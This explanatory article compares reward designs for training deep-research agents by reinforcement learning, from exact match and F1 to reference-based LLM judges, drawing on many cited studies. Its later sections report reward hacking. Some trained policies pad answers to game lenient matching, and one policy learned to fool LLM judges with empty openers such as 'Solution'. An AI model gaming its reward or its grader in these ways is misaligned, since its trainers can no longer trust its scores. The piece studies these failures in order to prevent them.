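# Rewards for training deep-research agents: exact match, code execution, LLM judges, checklists and per-step rewards compared

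## How a research agent is trained and what a reward does

A deep-research agent is a language model that works on a question over many steps. It searches the web, reads pages, sometimes writes and runs code, and then delivers an answer, a report or an experiment. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, and a growing number of research groups publish open ones. The underlying model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, but research also requires knowing when to search, what to search for, which page to open and when to stop.

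Developers can teach some of this by imitation, training the model to reproduce good worked examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation as a common first stage that gets the model to call its tools correctly and steadies early training. But good examples of long research are expensive to produce. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. The model tries a task, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training therefore reinforces whatever raises the reward, even if the research doesn't improve. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better.

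### One rollout, step by step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and one complete attempt at a task a rollout. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a short rollout in which the agent has to find the home town (city and state) of the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious. The agent first reasons about what it needs to find out, then writes a search query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the program running the model pauses it, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. The model then continues writing with the results in view.

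The agent's first search finds Britney Spears. Its second, for her birthplace, finds McComb, Mississippi, which is enough to answer the question. The agent still runs a third search, for the location of McComb, before giving "McComb, Mississippi" as its final answer. The trainers have stored a correct answer, called the reference answer, for every question. The agent's answer matches the reference answer here, so the rollout earns a reward of 1.

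A rollout is one long text in which the model's writing alternates with passages from the search engine. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved passages during the update, so training changes only the probabilities of the words the model wrote.

Other agents have more tools and different limits. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a search tool that returns addresses with short snippets, and a reading tool in which a smaller language model reads a page and answers a question about it. The agent has at most ten turns, and during training a malformed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of zero. In *Search-R1*, the program instead inserts a sentence telling the model that its action was incorrect and lets it try again, up to a fixed number of actions.

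### One score for many decisions

Most of these systems give a reward only at the end. Wan and colleagues set the reward for every earlier step to zero and score the last step by the quality of the answer. An outcome reward like this is easy to define because it only requires a way to check the final output, but it doesn't identify which earlier decisions deserve credit.

The Curious rollout shows the problem in miniature: the superfluous third search collects exactly as much credit as the two that found the answer. Another rollout from Jin and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. Asked for the title of the debut album by the rock band Weezer, the agent needed one search to find a page describing the band's self-titled debut, often known as "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the rollout failed, and a perfectly good search took the same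 blame as the final wording. (The answer is arguably right, which is a separate problem.)

Longer rollouts make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the credit problem, says agent rollouts typically last 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). If one bad tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of sensible later steps receive the same penalty.

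In principle, the credit a step deserves is the difference in average final reward between continuing from the same situation with that step and continuing with an alternative. Zhang shows that this comparison works if the trainers can restore the situation completely, including the state of the outside world. Doing so for every step would multiply the number of rollouts, and a live website may have changed in the meantime.

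Outcome rewards rely on averaging over thousands of rollouts. A useful kind of search appears more often in successes than in failures, so training reinforces it overall. A useless kind appears in both, so the updates for and against it roughly cancel. Averaging works, but it takes many rollouts, and more of them as the number of decisions per rollout grows. Scoring smaller units has a different drawback. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes credit for whole rollouts as coarse, and step-level comparisons as finer but subject to estimation noise that varies with the context.

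### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On a question the agent nearly always gets right, another success is no news; on one it nearly always fails, a success is worth a great deal. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline. An older standard method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the policy will do, and that second model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has since become the usual choice for research agents. It samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

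**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. GRPO assigns the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote in that rollout. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with a larger magnitude producing a stronger change. Other terms limit how far the policy moves in one update and how far it drifts from a reference model.

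A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out or RLOO, compares each rollout with the mean of the *other* rollouts in its group and skips the division. Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made the case for using it on language models. Leaving a rollout out of its own baseline sounds like a real difference, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that it only rescales the advantages by a constant, which the learning rate can absorb. As far as the advantage goes, the division is what separates the two methods. (GRPO also tends to reuse rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy, where RLOO draws fresh ones.)

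**Two of eight correct.** Suppose the agent attempts a question eight times under a 0/1 reward and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so two strong pushes upward balance six weak ones downward. The rarer the success, the stronger its push:

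| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct rollout | GRPO, wrong rollout | RLOO, correct rollout | RLOO, wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy questions. Bay and Yearick show that under 0/1 rewards, the total update from a question is proportional to that standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. Other things equal, a question with one success in eight attempts therefore moves the policy about 66% as much as an evenly split one with the division, and 44% as much without it.

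When all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. All the advantages are therefore zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update, even if some of the failures were instructive. The same happens when all eight are correct. If the agent's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability that all eight rewards are the same is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% for a question the agent solves half the time, about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty, and about 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Some algorithms, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample more questions to replace them, but the trainers have already spent compute on the discarded rollouts.

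A small bonus can create a misleading training signal in a group that would otherwise produce none. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but one rollout gets 0.01 for tidy formatting. That bonus is the only difference in reward within the group, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns it into an advantage of about +2.6, almost the same as a lone correct answer would have received. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) identifies such groups, which are common in long tasks with rare successes, as the extreme case of this amplification.

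If a language model scores four reports at 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, the mean is 0.83, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages. Shifting or stretching all the scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch. RLOO would preserve the tenfold difference in spread, giving the top report an advantage of +0.04 in the narrow group and +0.40 in the wide one.

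This matters because judges are not perfectly consistent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. The division does no harm when the reports differ in quality, because most of the spread is then signal. When they are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division magnifies it into a full-sized update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error that rises as the variance of the rewards falls. With the same noise, a spread ten times narrower raises that bound a hundredfold. Random noise slows learning but cancels out over many groups. A judge with a steady slight preference for, say, longer reports is more dangerous, because its errors all push in the same direction.

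Rewards of 0 and 1 largely avoid this kind of inflation. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the division rescales binary rewards by at most a factor of 1.51 relative to a constant, while fractional rewards have no such tight limit. Binary rewards can still be wrong, and a judge that marks a bad answer as correct does as much harm without the division as with it.

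### Four choices in every reward

The designer of a reward has to choose what checks the output, what standard it uses, how often it checks, and what scale it scores on. These choices are largely independent, but some combinations are much more common than others.

The checker can be a string comparison, a program or an LLM judge. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference after simple text clean-up, and an F1 reward gives partial credit for overlapping words. An execution reward comes from running the agent's code and measuring the result. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often against a checklist of criteria for the task. String comparison takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it marks correct answers wrong when their wording is unexpected. An LLM judge can often grade such answers correctly, but its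 own grading errors affect training.

Rewards also differ in scale. A binary reward records only success or failure. The worked examples show that this makes it resistant to small noise, but also that it gives no training signal when all rollouts succeed or all fail. A graded reward can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Whether this helps depends on how well differences in score track differences in quality.

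A reward can come once per rollout or once per step. *DeepSeekMath* includes a per-step version of GRPO, in which a process reward model, trained to score single steps, grades every step of every rollout in the group. The algorithm normalises these scores together and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Suppose the three searches in the Curious rollout had normalised scores of +1.0, +0.8 and −0.5, ignoring the final answer. Their advantages would be +1.3, +0.3 and −0.5. Training would then discourage the superfluous search even though the rollout ended in a correct answer. The superfluous search also lowers the advantages of the two useful ones, because it comes after them. All of this depends on the process reward model scoring steps accurately.

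The remaining choice is what to compare a rollout against. A pointwise reward scores each rollout on its own against something fixed, such as a reference answer or a checklist. A pairwise reward is based on which of two rollouts for the same task is better. GRPO also compares rollouts, but it does so using scores they have already received. Pairwise scoring compares the outputs themselves to produce those scores. It can find differences among reports that would all get 0.8 on their own, but beating seven poor reports doesn't show that a report is good.

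*Search-R1* uses nearly the simplest reward these choices allow. Once per rollout, it compares the agent's answer with a stored answer as strings and gives a score of 0 or 1. Many designs add several rewards together. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, lists agents whose reward combines the outcome with a bonus for correct format and a score for the quality of the retrieved evidence.

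### Answers, reports and experiments

How much freedom a designer has depends on what the agent must deliver. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) divides the field into agents that find short answers, agents that write reports, and agents that carry out their own research.

Short answers are easy to reward because each question has only one correct answer or a handful of them. Trainers can store these in advance and check an attempt with a string comparison or a brief look by a judge. Wan and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in their own work, which is that real users often ask abstract questions with a vast range of acceptable answers of varying quality, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

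A long report, such as a market analysis or a policy brief, has no single correct text to reproduce, because two excellent reports on the same question may share few sentences. Quality also includes factual accuracy, coverage, sound citations and clear structure, and a report can do well on one and badly on another. The reward therefore usually has to come from a judge, and the designer's main decision is what to ask it.

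Automatic scoring covers only part of an experiment. If the agent writes code to train a model or test a method, a program can run the code and measure the outcome without a judge. This measures how well the code did on the chosen metric, but not whether the hypothesis was new or worth testing. If nobody has tried a research idea yet, there is nothing to measure until someone builds it.

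## Exact match and word overlap: Search-R1 and its re-examination

Search-R1 dates from March 2025, which is old for this field. Its models have 3 or 7 billion parameters, and they search only a frozen copy of Wikipedia. According to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), it is still the most widely adopted baseline with an outcome reward. Much of the evidence on string-matching rewards therefore comes from its set-up.

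Jin and colleagues took their training questions from two public datasets with short reference answers. Natural Questions collects queries that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA collects questions that need facts from more than one page. For each query the agent wrote, a retrieval model returned the three best-matching passages from a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. The policy started from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, and PPO did the training. The reward was exact match on the final answer and nothing else. Jin and colleagues left out a bonus for correct format because the model already kept to the format. They also decided against a neural reward model, which would have added cost and complexity. (A later release from the project, PeterJinGo's *Search-R1-v0.3*, does add a format reward.)

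This reward was enough to teach a model to search. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) agent scored 0.431 on exact match. A model given one round of search results without any training scored 0.304, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 0.276. The 3B agent gained much less, scoring 0.303 compared with 0.270 for a single round of search. The 7B agent also searched more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

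A matching answer doesn't prove that the search worked. Zhao and colleagues checked 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets against the 2018 snapshot and found that 3,321 of them lacked supporting documents. The Search-R1 recipe still produced a correct answer at least once for 1,697 of these questions, presumably from memory or by luck. For 831 of those, every rollout in the group was correct, which gave GRPO no training signal. The other 866 had mixed results, so GRPO shifted the policy towards the rollouts that happened to guess well. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four training methods in the study. When Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, the choice of snapshot changed scores by about one point at most.

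### Three ways to compare two strings

Hugging Face's *exact match*, a standard implementation, converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces before comparing them. If a question has several acceptable reference answers, the highest score counts.

Cover exact match is more lenient. It gives 1 if the cleaned-up reference appears anywhere inside the cleaned-up answer, whatever else the answer contains.

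F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer), using their harmonic mean. This simplifies to:

**F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)**

Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama":

| Answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
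| 44th US president Barack Hussein Obama | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Michelle Obama | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Barack Obama or George W. Bush | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

"Michelle Obama" shares one word with the reference, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The long answer shares two of its six words, so its F1 score is also 0.5, from 2 × 2 / (6 + 2). Both answers score 0 on exact match, although the long one is correct. The long answer also scores 0 on cover exact match, because "Hussein" splits the name, while an answer that names two presidents without indicating which is correct gets full marks.

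With dates, F1 can even score a wrong answer above a correct but less specific one. Suppose the question is when Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja, and the reference answer is "12 December 1991". An agent that answers "1991" gets an F1 of 0.5, while one that answers "12 December 1990" gets 0.67. The correct date written as "December 12, 1991" gets an F1 of 1 but an exact match of 0.

F1 also pushes the policy towards slightly longer answers. With a two-word reference, omitting one word lowers the score to 0.67, while adding a wrong word to both correct ones lowers it only to 0.80. An agent that thinks a word is equally likely to be right or wrong therefore scores higher on average by including it. Under exact match, either mistake reduces the reward to zero.

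### One set-up, three rewards

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt Search-R1 with the same datasets, retrieval model and Wikipedia snapshot. Their 7B reproduction reached 0.403, short of the published 0.431. They then changed the prompt so that it no longer demanded written reasoning before every action, which raised the score to 0.422. With that prompt and PPO fixed, they trained on exact match, on F1, and on a version of F1 with two penalties:

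**F1+ = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it never answered)**

These are the average scores over the seven datasets:

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training with the plain F1 reward gave the lowest score in every column, including the two that measure F1. The agents wrote longer answers, as expected from how F1 is calculated, with a mean length of 2.85 in the first 250 steps, against 2.42 under exact match. The larger problem was that training with F1 became unstable and eventually collapsed.

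The lead of F1+ over the exact-match reward is less certain. On the 7B model, F1+ is ahead by 0.007 in average exact-match score, a quarter of the gap between the reproduction and the original. It was behind on two of the seven datasets. One of them, Bamboogle, has 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average, so changing four answers there would move the average by more than half of that lead. Xu and colleagues report one score per reward, with no spread across random seeds. They also have no run that combines exact match with the same two penalties, so the table doesn't show whether partial credit helped once the penalties were in place.

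Their experiments with REINFORCE give a second estimate of the effect of F1+. REINFORCE is an older, simpler algorithm than PPO and needs no second model to predict rewards. With exact match as the reward, the 7B model scored 0.437 and the 3B model 0.328. The final system, Search-R1++, uses the same algorithm and prompt with F1+, and scored 0.442 and 0.331. On the 3B model, the advantage of F1+ is only 0.003, compared with 0.024 under PPO. Most of the improvement from the reproduced Search-R1 to Search-R1++ therefore comes from the prompt and the algorithm.

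### Why the policy stopped answering

When the F1 run collapsed, the overall score and the share of rollouts with an answer fell together, while the accuracy of the remaining answers stayed about the same. The score therefore fell because the agent gave fewer answers. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and saw it on both model sizes. They attribute it to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which lets the policy drift into the simpler behaviour of not answering.

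This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match treats the two cases the same way. F1 gives a stronger reason to answer, since even "Michelle Obama" earns partial credit. Neither reward penalizes effort, so a policy gains nothing by doing less work. According to *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of how search agents weigh evidence, the best strategy under exact match is to guess whenever there is any chance of a match. Its training results support this. On questions whose evidence had been deleted, Search-R1 training cut the rate at which a 7B model declined to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps, across three seeds.

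Answer avoidance is thus better understood as a training failure than as a way to maximise the reward. When the agent nearly always gets a question wrong, giving no answer earns about the same reward as trying, so the reward doesn't correct a drift towards not answering. If the agent then also stops answering questions it could have got right, its score falls.

The collapse isn't unique to F1 either. With the original prompt and an *exact-match* reward, Xu and colleagues saw a similar ending. In one late rollout the agent had to say when the first Curious George book came out. It found a page giving 1941, then repeated "1941" in its reasoning again and again without ever submitting it. (The reference answer was 1939, so submitting it would have earned nothing anyway.)

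The penalties in F1+ break the tie, because after a search a wrong answer earns 0 and no answer earns −0.1. This difference is small, but it always favors answering, and it removed the collapse in the experiments. Under GRPO it would have a strong effect. In a group with seven wrong answers and one rollout that gives no answer, the rollout without an answer would get an advantage of −2.65.

The penalty for not searching guards against a different collapse, in which the agent stops searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a multi-agent system whose search component was rewarded only for the final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no searches rose from 0.5% to 100%, while 99.3% of runs still ended in an answer. Exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and to 19.2% by step 500. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that a final-answer reward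 won't always keep an agent searching. The score fell only modestly because the model could answer many questions from memory, so the reward was a weak sign that searching had stopped.

Penalizing searches has the opposite effect. In *PiCA* (2026), subtracting a penalty for each search step from the F1 reward sped up early learning, but performance collapsed after training step 100. *SAAS* (2026) also starts from F1, chosen over a binary score because it gives a smoother signal, but it penalizes searches only when the answer is fully correct, so searching less can't raise a wrong answer's score. On questions that need a search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond a minimum number.

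Because of the 0.1 penalty for not searching, an agent that correctly answers an easy question from memory gets only 0.9, so training encourages it to run a search it doesn't need.

### Studies that favour F1

Two other systems from 2025 provide evidence against exact match. R1-Searcher, which also trains a model to use a search engine, compared exact match with F1 on a 7B model and found F1 better. ZeroSearch, which replaces the search engine during training with a language model that writes the results, abandoned exact match because the trained model's answers grew too long.

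R1-Searcher's comparison was a side experiment with a single seed, and it changed more than the matching rule. Its exact-match reward gave −1 for a wrong answer, where Search-R1 gives 0. Whether this penalty put exact match at a disadvantage depends on the rest of the design. If the answer score is the whole reward, GRPO produces the same advantages from a scale of −1 to 1 as from 0 to 1. If the trainers add a format score, the wider scale doubles the weight of the answer relative to format. And if a rollout without an answer gets more than −1, not answering scores higher than answering wrongly, which would encourage the behaviour that Xu and colleagues wanted to prevent.

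The ZeroSearch result probably depends on how exact match was defined. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary experiments with an "exact match" reward, the policy wrote excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. This tactic can't work under strict exact match, where a single extra word brings the reward to zero, but it works very well under cover exact match, as the answer naming two presidents shows. The paper defines exact match strictly for evaluation but gives no formula for the training reward it dropped, so that reward most likely accepted any answer containing the reference. If so, the finding is a good argument against cover exact match but doesn't apply to strict exact match. This reading also fits the measurements of Xu and colleagues, whose exact-match agent wrote shorter answers than the F1 one.

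Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence for F1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with under a billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four linked facts. They compared exact match, plain F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted rollout, and ran each with three random seeds. Exact match gave the worst results at every seed, even when they measured the results by exact match. The best run raised the average score from 0.092 to 0.352. Training with plain F1 didn't collapse, even though that reward had no protection against answer avoidance.

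Sparse rewards are a plausible reason. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO with five rollouts per question. A model that succeeds on 9.2% of its attempts would get all five wrong about 62% of the time if every question were equally hard, and more often if difficulty varies. Those groups produce no update under exact match. Under F1 they still produce one, because some of the wrong answers share a word or two with the reference, but the update may favour an answer that names the wrong person, as in the Obama example.

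This may also explain why Xu and colleagues found the reverse. They tested the rewards with PPO, which took one rollout per question and compared its reward with a learned prediction. Without groups of rollouts that can all score the same and so give no training signal, F1 loses its main advantage and keeps its drawbacks. Their models were also larger and succeeded more often, so the exact-match reward was less sparse.

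Training length may also explain the difference. Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps and treat the first 250 as the stable phase. The runs of Jayadas and colleagues stopped at 180, 230 or 312 steps, and their main comparison uses the best checkpoint up to step 180, so they would have missed a collapse that takes longer to develop. The steps differ in size between the two studies, so the counts are only roughly comparable, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor a format bonus explains the difference, and that the trigger for the collapse is still unknown.

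F1 is therefore the better starting point for a small model that rarely succeeds. If a model already succeeds on a fair share of attempts, the choice between F1 and exact match matters less than whether the reward scores giving no answer lower than giving a wrong one.

### Cost and scope

All three matching rules take a few lines of code and cost almost nothing to run. The expense comes from producing the rollouts. Jayadas and colleagues paid roughly $120 to $140 to rent computers for one full pass through their training questions. For one 12-hour training run, Sun and colleagues put the cost of about 64,000 Google queries at $586.70, and the cost of the computers running their simulated search engine at $17.70 to $70.80.

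The rules suit questions with a short, stable answer that has one usual wording, such as a person, a place, a title or a year. They do badly when a correct answer can take many forms. A reference of "1.2 million" shares no words with "1,200,000", and the Weezer answer from the earlier rollout would have scored zero under F1 as well. The rules also ignore meaning. "Not Barack Obama" gets an F1 of 0.8 against the reference "Barack Obama", and F1 treats "London beat Paris" and "Paris beat London" as the same answer because it disregards word order.

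Reference answers also go out of date. One question in the Search-R1 data is when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, and the stored answer is 2017. That was right for a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but the team has made the playoffs again since. An agent that searches the live web and reports the current answer would be correct but get no reward.

An LLM judge given the reference answer can handle most differences in wording. No matching rule can grade long reports, and agents trained only on short answers, as in Search-R1, write weak reports.

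## Replacing word overlap with an LLM judge that knows the answer

Wan and colleagues at Pokee AI tested how much training improves when an LLM judge with the reference answer replaces F1. Their agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searched the live web through Google during training. The training questions came from the public datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The base agent learned by GRPO with F1 as its reward. Wan and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time, kept each change, and ran each setting three times. To compare the agents, they had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash grade the answers to 1,176 test questions from ten benchmarks.

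### The judge's task

The training judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a smaller model at a fifth of the price. A judge of this kind receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the searches, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The published prompt tells it to accept an answer only if it means the same as a reference. Paraphrases, small typos, converted units and other date formats pass. An empty answer fails, and so does one that adds claims contradicting the reference.

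The prompt also forbids the judge to work out the answer itself. The question is included only as context, so the judge just has to compare two short texts, which is far easier than doing the research that produced them.

Under one rule, an answer containing "maybe" or "I think" counts as incorrect, even if the guess is right. If this grade is used as a reward, an agent that expresses doubt gets the same zero as one that is confidently wrong.

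### How much the judge contributed

Wan and colleagues report that the judge "substantially outperforms" F1 as a reward. They show this in learning curves and don't state the gain as a number. The headline figures, a rise from 61.40% to 71.07% of test questions answered correctly, cover all of the changes together:

| Change, in order | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| LLM judge instead of F1 | substantially higher scores |
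| RLOO instead of GRPO | higher scores, longer rollouts, more pages read |
| 12,000 harder questions mixed in | slightly faster learning |
| Poor questions removed, the rest selected by difficulty | higher scores |
| Agent may recover from a malformed tool call at test time | 69.86% to 71.07% |

The last change accounts for 1.21 points and involves no training. The other 8.46 points come from the judge, the algorithm and the data combined. The largest gain was on GAIA, a benchmark of hard multi-step tasks, where the score rose from 26.2% to 49.2%, and the harder training questions may explain much of that gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the final agent did slightly worse than the base agent. The order of the changes also matters, because Wan and colleagues compared the judge with F1 under GRPO and on uncleaned questions, and the judge's advantage could be larger or smaller in the final recipe.

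The cheap judge seems to have been good enough. It gave the same verdict as the more expensive evaluation judge on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found the cheap judge wrong in 15 and the evaluation judge wrong in 13. The cheap judge had accepted a wrong answer in only four cases. Training with OpenAI's still cheaper GPT-5 Nano as the judge made no clear difference to the results.

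That last result matters more than the saving. Flash and Flash-Lite belong to the same model family and may share blind spots. If they do, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and an agent that learned to exploit one would also score well with the other. But the agent trained on an OpenAI model's verdicts did about as well when a Google model graded it, which is hard to explain if the gains came from quirks of Gemini. Wan and colleagues also read 100 of the evaluation judge's verdicts themselves and found strong agreement. (Even a perfect record on 100 verdicts would leave room for an error rate of up to about 3%.)

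Gemini-2.5-Pro filtered both the training questions and many of the test questions by the same criteria, so some of the benefit of cleaning may come from making the training questions resemble the test questions. Every question in the study also has a short answer, so the finding that inexpensive judges suffice applies to checking a name or a date against a reference and provides little evidence about grading a report.

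Wan and colleagues also tried a format bonus, a small reward for ending with an answer, even a wrong one. It had almost no effect. This seems surprising because Xu and colleagues prevented a collapse with penalties for not answering and not searching, and the bonus also favors a wrong answer over none. One possible reason is that Wan and colleagues trained for only 320 steps, about half as many as Xu and colleagues, so training may have ended before a collapse that the bonus could have prevented.

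### When the reference is wrong

The more closely a judge follows its instructions, the more faithfully it reproduces errors in the reference answer. As an example of poor data, Wan and colleagues cite a roundabout question about where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot. The stored answer is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park. An agent that answers "Phuket" is therefore correct but receives no reward. Exact match and F1 have the same problem because they also measure agreement with the stored answer.

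The effect of a wrong reference on training depends on whether the policy ever produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. If no rollout matches the wrong reference, every reward is zero and the question only wastes compute. If some rollouts match it, training reinforces the error. For example, if seven of eight rollouts give the true answer and one matches the wrong reference, GRPO gives the wrong one an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38.

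To clean their data, Wan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro keep a question only if it was clear, all its stored answers were correct and no other answer was valid. This removed 62% of the original training questions and 39% of the added ones. The filter also drops vague questions and questions with several right answers, and Gemini will have made some mistakes, so these figures aren't error rates for the references. But they suggest that researchers have been training search agents on a lot of questions that no reference-based reward can score fairly.

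Wan and colleagues then selected questions by difficulty. They drew 256 rollouts per question and kept the original questions that the agent got right 2.5% to 50% of the time, and the harder ones that it got right 2.5% to 10% of the time, which left 5,512 questions. Screening the roughly 12,000 questions that survived cleaning takes about 3 million rollouts, far more than the roughly 164,000 needed for 320 training steps with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

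Selecting questions by difficulty also makes wrong reference answers a bigger problem. It discards the harmless questions, whose wrong reference the agent never matches, and keeps those whose wrong reference the agent sometimes matches. If the agent answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time and gives the wrong stored answer the other 5%, the question gets the same score as a hard one that the agent answers correctly 5% of the time. Cleaning the references therefore matters more when trainers also select for difficulty. Wan and colleagues tested the two steps together, so their results don't show how much each one helped.

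Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage in other domains. They trained a 7B model on maths problems with wrong, model-generated reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 8% to 10% when all of them were. Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in the data behind that claim were correct.

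Their second experiment used real annotation errors. They took 600 tasks that require turning a question into a database query and corrected the references by hand, changing 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected set gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set. None of the five modified training algorithms they tried on the maths data made up for the errors.

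None of those algorithms changed the references. Yang and colleagues replace a reference during training with the most common answer among the rollouts, if that answer has stayed the most common and its share is rising. When half of the references had been swapped for strings the model was unlikely to produce, this method raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. Ordinary training reached about the same score with a tenth of the references wrong. It is doubtful that the method would work for research agents, because on a question that an agent gets right one time in twenty, the most common answer may well be a mistake shared by many rollouts, perhaps one that many websites repeat.

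### Answers that fool the judge

Random errors by the judge do limited harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold for yes/no rewards: the policy keeps improving as long as the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and gets worse once that reverses. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced the threshold. A judge with as few known errors as Flash-Lite is far from it.

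But if the judge wrongly accepts some kind of answer, the policy learns to produce more of it, and the judge's error rate rises. Wrong rejections can also be systematic. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training across many environments, warns that false zeros correlate with the agent's behaviour, so they bias learning as well as adding noise.

The worst cases are almost comically simple. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, which had the reference answer in front of it, kept marking them correct. They then gave ten such non-answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on maths and general reasoning questions:

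| Judge | Agreement with humans (1 = perfect) | Non-answers accepted, average | Non-answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

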